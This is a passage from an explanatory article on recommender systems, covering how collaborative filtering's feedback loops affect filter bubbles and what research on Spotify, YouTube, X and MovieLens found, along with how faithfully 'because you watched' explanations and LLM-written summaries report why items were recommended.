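| Starting point | 1 and 3 | 7 and 9 | 9 | 1 |
| More alike | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Narrower | 1.5 and 2.5 | 7.5 and 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Broader | 0 and 6 | 4 and 10 | 4 | 9 |

In the "more alike" row, the viewers watch exactly the same videos, although neither watches a narrower range than at the start. In the "narrower" row, they differ from each other as much as before, but each watches a narrower range. Anwar and colleagues define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. This ratio is 9 at the start, 0 in the "more alike" row and 36 in the "narrower" row.

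### How a recommendation changes the log

The example log of six people and five videos is small enough to follow one turn of the loop:

1. **Exposure.** User 3 has watched the bread-baking video A and the hit music video D. The item-to-item filter recommends the pasta video B.
2. **Click.** User 3 watches B.
3. **Retraining.** The program recomputes the similarities. A and B now have three viewers in common instead of two, and their cosine rises from 0.67 to 0.87.
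4. **More exposure.** The hit used to be A's closest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.71. B has now overtaken it, so the next person who has watched only A gets B as the first recommendation.

The result would have been different if the system had shown user 3 the chess lesson C and user 3 had watched that:

| | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of B and C | Cosine of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
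| User 3 watches the pasta video | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0 |
| User 3 watches the chess lesson | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The similarity between two videos therefore depends partly on which videos the recommender showed. The column for the new bread video E stays empty after retraining because the filter never recommends it.

Popularity can grow in the same way. Suppose two equally good videos have 60 and 40 viewers, and the system shows only the more popular one to the next 100 people. If half of them watch it, it will have 110 viewers, and its share of all views will have risen from 60% to 73%.

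The strength of these effects is hard to measure from logs, because a click on a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the visit. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a customer who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The customer might have searched for a hat anyway. By simple click counts, recommenders account for roughly 10–30% of a site's activity, but this probably overstates their effect, possibly by a lot.

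Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call the problem *algorithmic confounding* in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. The log mixes users' own preferences with the influence of earlier recommendations, which also distorts offline tests. A log from a site that uses collaborative filtering contains many choices that a collaborative filter suggested, so a similar filter will probably predict them well. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, whose data researchers use very widely.

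### Why a collaborative filter can't recognize narrowing

Suppose someone's recommendations shift over a year from a mix of baking, chess and music to baking alone. A pure collaborative filter cannot detect this shift because it has no information about which videos are about baking.

The filter could still measure how spread out the embeddings are in a person's history, which can work fairly well because behaviour tends to group items by genre. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured the diversity of people's listening with song embeddings that Spotify had learned from over 850 million playlists. They averaged the embeddings of all the songs each listener played, then scored the listener by the typical cosine between a song and that average.HIgher scores indicate more specialised listening. The score had a correlation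 of −0.77 with a measure of how evenly people spread their listening over genres, so it captured much of the same variety.

Such a measure can mislead, though, because the feedback loop changes the embeddings as well as the recommendations. If a platform recommends the chess lesson to every baker and many of them watch it, the embeddings of the chess lesson and the bread video move closer together. Someone who watched both would then appear to have a narrower range, although neither video has changed.

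The range of political views a person reads is even harder to measure with embeddings. People who follow politics closely may read columnists from both sides, which gives opposing columnists similar embeddings. If one of these readers stopped reading one side, the range measured from the embeddings might barely change. Two columnists who agree on everything may also have very different embeddings because one writes for pensioners and the other for students.

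Labels for subject or viewpoint would let engineers measure how much recommendations narrow, but they wouldn't prevent the narrowing. If someone clicks most often on baking, a model trained to predict clicks will recommend baking whether or not items are labeled by subject. Engineers have to add variety as a separate goal, and they can use the content of items to define it.

### Simulating repeated retraining

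Chaney and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with 100 users and a catalogue that gained ten new items in every round. Users had fixed tastes and chose one item per round, never the same one twice. Before choosing, they knew nearly all of an item's value to them, but the order of the list also affected their choices. Users would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked 6.3 times as valuable.

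The researchers compared six recommenders:

- a popularity list
- matrix factorization
- a social filter, which relied on the choices of a user's friends
- a content-based recommender, which had yes/no attributes for each item and learned how much each user liked each attribute
- random recommendations
- an ideal recommender with access to the true value of every item to every user

In some runs they trained the recommenders only once, after 50 rounds. In others they retrained them in every round, 90 times in all.

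The main measure was the overlap between two users' histories, which is the number of items both consumed divided by the number at least one consumed. Two people with 50 items each and 10 in common have an overlap of 10/90, or 0.11. Some overlap is desirable, because people with the same taste should get many of the same items. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each result with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

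After a single training, the overlap between users' histories rose slightly and then returned to its level under the ideal recommender. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. This excess similarity grew with each cycle without making the recommendations more valuable to users. Users who got less value from the system also tended to have histories that overlapped more with those of their nearest neighbours.

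When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, the popularity list made the paired users most alike, followed by matrix factorization and the social filter at about the same level. The content-based recommender made them least alike, though still more alike than the ideal recommender did. But when they paired each user with the most similar other user, the content-based recommender and matrix factorization had comparable effects. The content-based recommender also did better than matrix factorization at spreading consumption over more items.

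Using content reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The content-based recommender had fixed descriptions of the items, but it still learned users' preferences from choices that its earlier recommendations had influenced. A real system would also make mistakes when extracting the items' attributes from text, sound or images.

The simulation measured how many items two people shared. It did not measure how varied each person's items were, so it provides little evidence about filter bubbles in the sense of a narrower range for one person.

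### Why matching on content may narrow people more

Content-based recommenders may keep people within one subject more than collaborative filters do. In the example log, user 1 has watched the bread video, the pasta video and the hit. A content-based recommender would suggest the new bread video, while the item-to-item filter recommends the chess lesson. The lesson scores 0.33 for the viewer it shares with the pasta video and 0.71 for those it shares with the hit. It takes user 1 to a new subject, but the filter recommends it mainly because the hit resembles everything.

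Anwar and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation of 1,000 users over 100 rounds. Each item had a numerical quality and genre, and each user had a preferred genre. An item's value to a user was its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's preferred genre. For a user who preferred genre 2, an item with quality 100 and genre 3 was worth 99, while an item with quality 105 and genre 5 was worth 102. Users had only rough estimates of quality and genre, which they combined with whatever information the recommender provided.

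When the recommender gave accurate genres, users stayed close to their preferences and the filter bubble effect became stronger. Each user consumed a narrower range of items than without any recommendations, and users with different tastes had less in common.

Information about past consumption had the opposite effect. Anwar and colleagues tested counts of how often people had consumed each item, counts that gave more weight to similar users, and both together. All three made users much more alike and weakened the filter bubble effect, but hardly changed how varied each person's consumption was on average. Most users had preferences near the middle of the scale, so items in the middle got the most viewers, and their high counts then attracted people with unusual tastes. These people mostly moved their range towards the mainstream rather than broadening it.

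The simulation's genre condition gave users perfect information and let them choose for themselves, whereas a real content-based recommender selects items using imperfect descriptions, so the simulation doesn't quite compare a content-based recommender with a collaborative one. Simulation results also conflict on individual narrowing. In some simulations based on real film ratings, matrix factorization reduced the variety of what it recommended to each person.

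Still, both simulations found that content-based recommendations keep people with different tastes further apart. Chaney and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because it is closer to what users would ideally consume. Anwar and colleagues consider it a stronger filter bubble but don't say that a weaker one is always better. A music service may want to preserve unusual tastes, while a news service may want its readers to have some stories in common.

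Content can also broaden what people consume if engineers use it differently. Anwar and colleagues tried recommending the most popular items within each genre. This made users more alike but greatly increased the variety of items each person consumed. The method combines behaviour with content, since it uses consumption counts to find popular items and genre labels to group them.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, 2019) explains why people might consume a narrower range of items over time even without a recommender. Someone who enjoyed one item expects to enjoy similar ones, so they gradually settle in one part of the catalogue. Recommendations make exploring the rest less risky by providing information about it. But they also direct many people to the same items, so people's choices become more alike even though each person consumes a wider range.

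### Collaborative filtering on MovieLens

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) is the most direct field test of collaborative filtering here, because it uses data from MovieLens, which recommends films based on users' ratings. The data spans 17 years, according to Communications of the ACM. The study measures variety with the tag genome, a detailed description of each film's content, because similarity computed from ratings doesn't show how similar two films are in content.

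Nguyen (2014), who led the study, describes how it separated users who took recommendations from those who didn't. The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, which MovieLens had asked for, and the ratings from the next three months, when people often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. Users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks formed the "following" group, and those who never took any formed the "ignoring" group.

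The recommended films became slightly more similar over time. The films that people watched also became more similar, but less so among users who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Nguyen suggested to Communications of the ACM that people are reluctant to take a risk on an unfamiliar film.

This fits the explanation of Aridor and colleagues, but the study didn't assign people to groups at random. People who accept recommendations may already be more adventurous or watch more films. Still, a narrowing in what people watch over time isn't enough to show that a recommender caused it, since the range narrowed more for people who ignored the recommender.

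### Personalized listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about music. They analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify users in July 2019. For nearly all users, the songs Spotify chose were less varied than those they chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to move away from Spotify's selections and towards their own playlists and searches.

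The study tests programmed listening in general, not only personalization. Spotify's selections included personalized playlists, playlists by human editors, and radio stations built around one song, which are supposed to sound coherent. Anderson and colleagues also leave open whether recommendations narrow people's taste, or whether people use them when they want more of the same and look for music on their own when they want something new.

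*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger causal evidence from a two-week randomized experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them got a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home page. In one condition, a neural network chose the podcasts from each person's music listening and demographic details. In the other, the shelf contained the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

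Personalization increased the number of podcasts people played by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one, the variety of categories in each person's listening was 11.5% lower with personalization, and the differences between people's listening were 6.0% greater.

The 11.5% isn't a purely causal estimate, because personalization also led more people to try podcasts, and the newcomers may have had narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either condition. Their variety fell by 0.07 on a scale where listening to a single category scores 0 and splitting time equally between two scores 0.69. Part of the drop may come from podcasts with fewer category tags. The narrowing also extended slightly beyond the recommendations, with variety per person 3.3% lower in the rest of the app.

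This experiment tests whether more personalization narrows the range of podcasts people play. It doesn't compare co-consumption with content, since both shelves used people's behaviour to choose recommendations. It doesn't test a feedback loop either, because Spotify didn't update the recommendations during the experiment and hid the shelf once someone had played a podcast.

Holtz and colleagues note that another field experiment, by Lee and Hosanagar, found the reverse: recommendations left individual variety unchanged or increased it, but made sales less diverse overall. Individual variety can rise while group variety falls. If four people who each consumed a different item all switch to the same two items, each person's range doubles while the group's shrinks from four items to two. Holtz and colleagues attribute the different results to differences in the algorithms, the settings and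 the measures of diversity. Their own experiment compared personalized recommendations with a popularity list for each demographic group, and such lists naturally give people more in common.

Other studies of music also give mixed results. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify listened to more music and that, after adjusting for this increase, their listening became less like that of other listeners. That is an effect of the whole service, including its enormous catalogue, and not just of its recommendations. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener.

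### Partisan videos on YouTube

Evidence about echo chambers has to come from political content, because watching one kind of music is different from hearing only one political side. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared what real people watched with what they might have watched if they had only followed recommendations.

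The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many who watched far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. Of the other three, one watched the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

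On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Recommendations also led to more moderate videos after a burst of far-right ones. The researchers found no consistent effect on the videos' popularity.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond to a change in taste. After 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, some accounts switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations were as moderate as a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to adjust but the sidebar didn't.

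These are tests of YouTube's whole recommender, which uses more than co-consumption, so they can't show which part had the moderating effect. They also apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation. The accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Earlier recommendations had also influenced the real viewing histories, so these histories don't show what people would have watched without a recommender. The study is good evidence that following YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos didn't make viewing more extreme, but weaker evidence about how people's preferences formed over several years.

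Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether narrower recommendations change people's opinions. Their paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a website that resembled YouTube and controlled its recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" of increasingly partisan videos. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect.

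The researchers decided how partisan the recommendations would be, so the study doesn't test collaborative filtering, engagement ranking or any other particular kind of personalization. It shows that a short period in a filter bubble has little effect on attitudes, whatever produced the bubble. It can't rule out a gradual effect over months, or an effect on people who seek out such videos.

### Political posts on X

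An experiment on X did find a change in opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people kept their usual feed and others had to switch.

About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party didn't change.

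Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following the accounts they discovered through the algorithm. Turning the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. This feedback loop doesn't require retraining, because a recommendation leads someone to follow an account and that account supplies the next posts.

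A browser extension recorded what some participants would see in each feed:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
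| Conservative share of political posts shown to Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

The algorithm favoured popular posts, though some of their likes must have come from people it had already shown them to. Its effect on political echo chambers was mixed. Democrats saw a larger share of conservative posts than in the chronological feed, but the algorithm promoted activists on the user's own side more strongly than those on the other side. Both feeds were very one-sided for Democrats, which suggests that the accounts people choose to follow are a cause.

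The experiment compares X's engagement-based feed as a whole with a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed added posts from strangers, changed the order and hid some posts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of shared audiences. It also took place in 2023, well before X published the code for Phoenix. Gauthier and colleagues describe an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, in which switching users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. This agrees with their own result for switching the algorithm off, but doesn't show what switching it on would have done.

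Gauthier and colleagues describe another experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This did affect how people felt about the other party. The extension selected posts by their content, so the experiment is evidence that the content of a feed can matter politically, even if the platform's ranking model doesn't process that content.

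### How far co-consumption is to blame

The strongest objection to co-consumption is that the feedback loop favors popular items over new and obscure ones. In a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, matrix factorization concentrated consumption more than a content-based recommender did. But a bestseller list creates the same loop without comparing audiences, and in that simulation it made users more alike than matrix factorization did.

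Co-consumption is probably less to blame for narrowing the range of what individuals consume. On MovieLens, that range narrowed less for people who used a collaborative filter than for those who ignored it. The Spotify experiment did find narrowing, but this was attributed to personalization, which a content-based system would also provide. A system that recommends more of the same subject could well narrow the range further, although only simulations support this so far.

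None of these experiments can separate the effect of co-consumption on political echo chambers from the effects of other causes. Co-consumption could contribute, because a collaborative filter will learn to separate the posts conservatives read from the posts liberals read, if they differ, without any information about politics. But the filter would also connect the two groups wherever their audiences overlap, such as in sport or music. X's conservative tilt might come from co-consumption, the weights on different reactions, differences in how much users post, or other decisions by the company.

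To isolate the effect of co-consumption, a platform would have to randomly assign users to one of two retrieval systems, one based on shared audiences and the other on content, and keep the ranking target and layout the same. It would need to retrain each system only on its own users' behaviour for several months, since a shared log would mix the two feedback loops. Researchers could then measure each person's range of subjects and viewpoints with labels that neither system had used.

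## Why explanations from co-consumption say little

A pure collaborative filter has no data on the content of its items, so its explanations can't identify which property of a recommended item should appeal to someone.

The filter's explanation to user 3, based on the example log, could truthfully include that two of the three people who watched the bread video A also watched the pasta video B, and that this is more than chance would produce. It couldn't include that B is about food, that B is easy to follow, or that user 3 seems to enjoy cooking.

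In Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern and colleagues' *What should we watch tonight?*, two models trained on MovieLens data predicted that Xiao, a young writer, would like *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. Xiao gave it 1 star out of 5. Both models were wrong, although one also used the films' genres and the viewers' occupations. The rating shows that Xiao disliked the film but not what Xiao disliked about it, which could have been the vampires, the jokes or the acting.

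### Where "because you watched" comes from

An item-to-item filter's score is a sum of similarities, so a program can easily list its parts. For user 3, the pasta video's score of 1.374 is the sum of 0.667 from the bread video A and 0.707 from the hit music video D. A program that explains the recommendation by its largest part would therefore label the pasta video "because you watched" the music video.

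The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain why user 3 got the pasta video and not the chess lesson C. The hit adds 0.707 to the chess lesson's score as well. The bread video adds 0.667 to the pasta video's score and nothing to the chess lesson's, which is why the pasta video ranked higher. "Because you watched" can mean either that an item added the most to the score or that it moved the recommended video ahead of the others, and the user can't tell which from the wording.

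People may also read a reason into the phrase "Because you watched the bread video." It sounds as if the recommendation is about food, but the filter only found an overlap between two audiences. The filter would produce the same phrase if the overlap came from a shared account or a delivery offer.

*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that an obscure or barely relevant item may meet the formal definition of a cause and still seem misleading to the user. Its method therefore removes items that don't fit the user's profile from their history before searching for the cause. The resulting explanations match the user's tastes more closely, but they can't mention a removed item even if it influenced the recommendation.

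### Tracing a score through latent factors

Matrix factorization is harder to explain because its score is a sum over factors rather than past items, and the factors have no fixed meaning. Al-Hazwani and colleagues introduce it with an example that is easy to follow because it has only two factors, labelled "comedy" and "horror". They note that predictions can no longer be interpreted this way with a realistic number of factors.

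An engineer can still work backwards from the user's embedding to the history that produced it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky did this for their television recommender. If the item embeddings stay fixed, the prediction for user *u* and show *i* becomes

prediction = Σⱼ *s*ᵤ(*i*, *j*) × *c*ᵤⱼ,

where the sum runs over the shows *j* that the user watched, *c*ᵤⱼ is the confidence in each observation, and *s*ᵤ(*i*, *j*) is a similarity between the two shows. This looks like the item-to-item sum, and a program can use its largest terms for a "because you watched" line. But the similarity depends on the user's whole history, including what the user didn't watch, so the same two shows can be similar for one person and less so for another.

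The single factor learned from the example log shows how much absences can matter. User 3's value on that factor, 0.47, is a sum over the videos. Each term is user 3's entry for the video (1 or 0), minus the video's average, times the video's factor. Multiplying each term by the pasta video's factor of 0.37 gives its contribution to the predicted score for B:

| Source of user 3's score for the pasta video | Item-to-item filter | One-factor model |
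|---|---|---|
| Watched the bread video A | 0.667 | 0.12 |
| Watched the hit music video D | 0.707 | 0 |
| Had not watched the chess lesson C | none | 0.12 |
| Had not watched the pasta video B | none | −0.07 |
| Average for the pasta video | none | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.374 | 0.67 |

Both methods recommend the pasta video, but the largest contribution in one is zero in the other. In the factor model, not watching the chess lesson counts exactly as much as watching the bread video. The explanation "Because you didn't watch a chess lesson" would seem strange to users, but it is as true as the more usual "Because you watched a bread video".

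### Persuading people and helping them choose

An explanation can aim to persuade someone to accept a recommendation, help them judge whether the item suits them, or report what caused the system to choose it. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein et al., 2025) uses the term *fidelity* for how well an explanation reports the cause, and notes that most research has looked at persuasiveness, clarity and user satisfaction instead.

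*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000), the best-known early study, measured how persuasive explanations were. In the study, 78 MovieLens users saw 21 film recommendations, each with a different explanation display, and rated how likely they were to go and see each film on a scale from 1 to 7. The most persuasive display, with an average of 5.25, was a simple bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film, grouped into good, neutral and bad. Displays with no extra information scored about 4.5. A more complex graph of the same kind of data scored slightly lower than that, so more detail about people with similar tastes didn't necessarily help.

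The second-highest score, 5.19, went to a statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time in the past. This statement would be the same for any recommendation, so it gives no information about the film. A display that named a favourite actor or actress scored 4.92, so content was persuasive too, but less so than the bar chart.

Herlocker and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 210 users, to test whether explanations led to better choices. The result was inconclusive, although 86% of the people who had used the explanations wanted MovieLens to keep them.

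Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested this second aim more directly in *Explaining Recommendations*. Their 34 participants, mostly students, used a book recommender that combined content with collaborative filtering. For each recommended book, participants saw only an explanation, with the title and author hidden, and guessed how they would rate the book from 1 to 5. They then looked at the book's description and reviews and rated it again, and the two ratings should agree if the explanation was good.

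| Explanation | Average first rating minus second rating | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of similar users' ratings | +0.45 | −0.02 |
| Keywords from the book's description | −0.24 | 0.34 |
| The user's own past ratings that had most influence | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The bar chart, the most persuasive display in the earlier study, made people overrate the books by almost half a point, and their guesses were unrelated to their later opinions. Keywords made people underrate the books slightly but gave them some idea of which ones they would like. With the list of influential past ratings, the average error was near zero because people guessed too high about as often as too low, but their guesses correlated only weakly with their later opinions.

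The chart probably failed because the charts for recommended books nearly all look favourable, so they can't help anyone choose between them. A better design wouldn't change this, because a collaborative filter recommends a book when similar people liked it. Keywords differ from book to book even when the predicted ratings are the same.

The study was small, and even the keywords had only a modest correlation. Participants also gave their second rating after a closer look at the book's description, not after reading the book, so the experiment didn't test whether an explanation matched the experience of reading. It still shows that persuading people and informing them can require different displays.

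### Testing whether the named items were the cause

Neither study tested fidelity. Researchers usually test it by deleting the items named in an explanation from the user's history and running the recommender again. If "because you watched X and Y" gives most of the cause, the recommended item should rank lower without X and Y.

Barkan and colleagues ran this test on several recommenders. They compared a simple explanation, which names the past items most similar to the recommended one by cosine, with a method of their own called SPINRec. The table shows how often the top recommendation stayed in the top five after they deleted the named items:

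| Recommender and data | Two most similar items deleted | Four most similar items deleted | SPINRec's top two deleted | SPINRec's top four deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, films | 98.7% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 91.1% |
| Variational autoencoder, films | 97.6% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| Neural collaborative filtering, films | 90.6% | 76.2% | 86.4% | 63.7% |
| Matrix factorization, music | 78.9% | 58.6% | 72.2% | 45.8% |

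When matrix factorization was used to recommend films, deleting the two most similar films from a user's history almost never changed the recommendation. Even without the four films that SPINRec picked as the best explanation, the recommended film kept 94% of its original score on average, because the score depended a little on films throughout the user's history.

An explanation isn't proven false if the recommendation remains after the items it names are deleted from the user's history. If someone has watched 30 thrillers, each may contribute to the next recommendation without any of them being necessary. But an explanation that names only two of the 30 gives a small part of the cause as if it were the whole.

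SPINRec does better partly because it accounts for items a person never watched. It gradually changes another user's history into that person's, adding up how much each item changes the recommended item's score along the way. Starting from an empty history would miss the effect of unwatched items, because they would stay at zero throughout. SPINRec repeats the calculation from several other users' histories and keeps the explanation that does best on a fidelity measure, which gives it an advantage in tests that use similar measures.

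Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, measured how many films they had to delete from a user's history to push the top recommendation out of the top five. Such a set of deletions is a *counterfactual explanation* because it describes a different history that would have led to a different result. With an autoencoder trained on MovieLens data, they had to delete between 10 and 21 films on average, depending on how they chose the films. These averages exclude searches that needed fewer than three films, which made up at most 7% of the successful searches, and searches that needed more than 50, which counted as failures.

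A truthful explanation in this sense would often list a dozen or more titles, too many for most people to make sense of. The obvious next step is to have a language model summarize the list.

### Text written after the choice

Cahlik and colleagues gave three small language models a sample of up to 20 films from the counterfactual set and up to 20 others from the same history. The input included only release years and genres, so that the models couldn't use information about the titles from their training. Each model generated a short completion of "because you watched", such as "drama films from 1960s to 1990s".

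The researchers then trained classifiers on human judgments to score the results. *Correctness* is the share of the causal films that fit the description. *Informativeness* subtracts the share of the user's other films that fit it as well, because a description that fits everything explains nothing. Averaged over users, the scores for the various combinations of models and methods were:

- 0.59 to 0.91 for the quality of the language
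- 0.29 to 0.52 for correctness
- 0.07 to 0.22 for informativeness

The explanations usually read well, but each typically fitted between a third and a half of the films that had caused the recommendation, and many of the films that hadn't. One explanation, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", got full marks for language but fitted 25% of the sampled causal films and 45% of the others in the user's history.

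Further training on preferred examples usually raised correctness, but sometimes by making the text vaguer. In the combination with the highest correctness, that score rose from 0.32 to 0.52, but informativeness rose only from 0.11 to 0.13, and the descriptions then also fitted about 39% of the other films.

Cahlik and colleagues read their results more favourably and conclude that the summaries remain grounded in the films that caused the recommendation. The language models had a difficult task, since one phrase about genres and decades can't cover 20 varied films. The recommender may have added to the difficulty because it chose from item IDs, so the films behind a recommendation need not share a genre or a decade. The language models were also given those films as input, whereas a model that sees only the recommended item and the user's history has to guess which films mattered.

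Many explanation generators learn from customer reviews instead. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses a customer's opinion with the system's reasons. Their examples of generated explanations include "the pool is a good size" for a hotel and "this is a great movie" for a film. A customer might write either in a review, but neither explains why a system chose that item for that person.

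The generated text is often unsupported even as a prediction of the user's opinion. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six generators on Amazon products. They split each text into single statements and checked them against the customer's actual review. The texts scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, but the reviews supported only 4% to 33% of the statements, depending on the generator and the type of product. Some of the unsupported statements may have been true of the product, since customers don't mention everything. Kabongo and Guigue also didn't examine what caused the recommendations, so their test measures a different failure from the one in Cahlik and colleagues' study.

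*Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) distinguishes explanations that mention a feature the item lacks from those that mention a real feature that doesn't matter to the user. An explanation of a collaborative filter's choice can avoid both errors and still misstate the cause. "We recommend this pasta video because you enjoy cooking" could be true of the video and of user 3, and it might help user 3 decide. But it would be false as an account of why the filter chose the video, because the filter had no information about cooking.

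One remedy is to make the explanation part of the decision. Sani and colleagues first use a language model to extract users' needs and items' features from reviews. A second model predicts from these whether the user will like the item. They then calculate which features influenced the prediction most, and a language model writes the explanation from those features alone. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) uses written guidelines to steer the recommendation and shows them to the user. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) feeds generated explanations into the prediction, and reports that they contained information relevant to the model's predictions and agreed with the reasons consumers gave. *From latent factors to language* (2025) uses a version of matrix factorization built to be interpretable. Each of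 these methods depends on a suitable recommender, so none can find content-based reasons in an ordinary ID-based model that doesn't use them.

### What Article 27 requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose how their recommenders work. The duty covers services that publish material from users or outside sellers, such as YouTube, X and Amazon's marketplace. It probably doesn't cover a film service that offers only its own licensed catalogue, which would exclude many "because you watched" rows.

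Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language. These parameters must "explain why certain information is suggested to the recipient of the service" and include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The platform must also describe any options for changing the parameters, such as an editable list of inferred interests. If it offers several ways of ordering the feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the feed.

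The law doesn't require platforms to use content or to invent content-based reasons. Under the Act's introductory text, in Prighter's *Recital 70*, platforms should disclose when they prioritize information based on profiling and online behaviour. An honest disclosure for a collaborative filter would therefore be mostly about behaviour.

"We use engagement signals" would probably not satisfy Article 27 on its own, because it doesn't identify the most significant signals or explain their relative importance. A fuller statement might be that the platform ranks videos by predicted watch time, relies mainly on the viewing histories of the user and similar viewers, and gives these the most weight because they predict viewing best. That seems to satisfy the wording of the article. It would explain how the feed works in general, but not why a user was shown a particular video, because it would be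 the same for every user and every video.

Article 27 places the duty in the terms and conditions, which suggests a general description and not an explanation beside each item, although the recital's reference to users understanding how information is prioritized "for them" could support a more demanding reading. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, described Article 27 as "some progress" at a time when details of platforms' recommendations were scarce. Publishing more technical detail doesn't necessarily explain an individual recommendation either. For example, outsiders can't trace a particular recommendation on X from its published ranking weights.

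Data protection law may give some people a right to a more specific explanation. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) leave open the possibility that showing someone particular content counts as an automated "decision" under the General Data Protection Regulation, particularly if the consequences are serious. People subject to such decisions can request meaningful information about the logic involved. An ordinary film or shopping recommendation is unlikely to qualify, but a recommended job or loan might. Even then, if the system used only collaborative filtering, a truthful explanation could cite only the person's own recorded behaviour and that of people with overlapping histories. A system would need to have processed the job description to explain why the job suited the person's skills.

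## Recommenders that describe the item itself

A content-based recommender compares videos by what is in them, so it can suggest the new bread-baking video E before anyone has watched it. The description of each video can range from a few keywords to an embedding computed by a language model.

### Matching keywords

Suppose a program has extracted three keywords from the title and description of each video in the example log:

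| Video | Keywords |
|---|---|
| A: bread-baking video | bread, dough, oven |
| B: pasta video | pasta, dough, sauce |
| C: chess lesson | chess, opening, pawn |
| D: hit music video | song, guitar, chorus |
| E: new bread-baking video | bread, dough, yeast |

The program turns each video into a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each keyword in the catalogue. It can then use the same cosine formula as an item-to-item filter, with keywords in place of viewers. A and E have three keywords each and share two, so their cosine is 2/√(3 × 3) = 2/3. A and B share only "dough" and score 1/3, while A scores 0 with both the chess lesson and the hit. When the videos were compared by shared audience, the hit was A's closest neighbour and E had no score.

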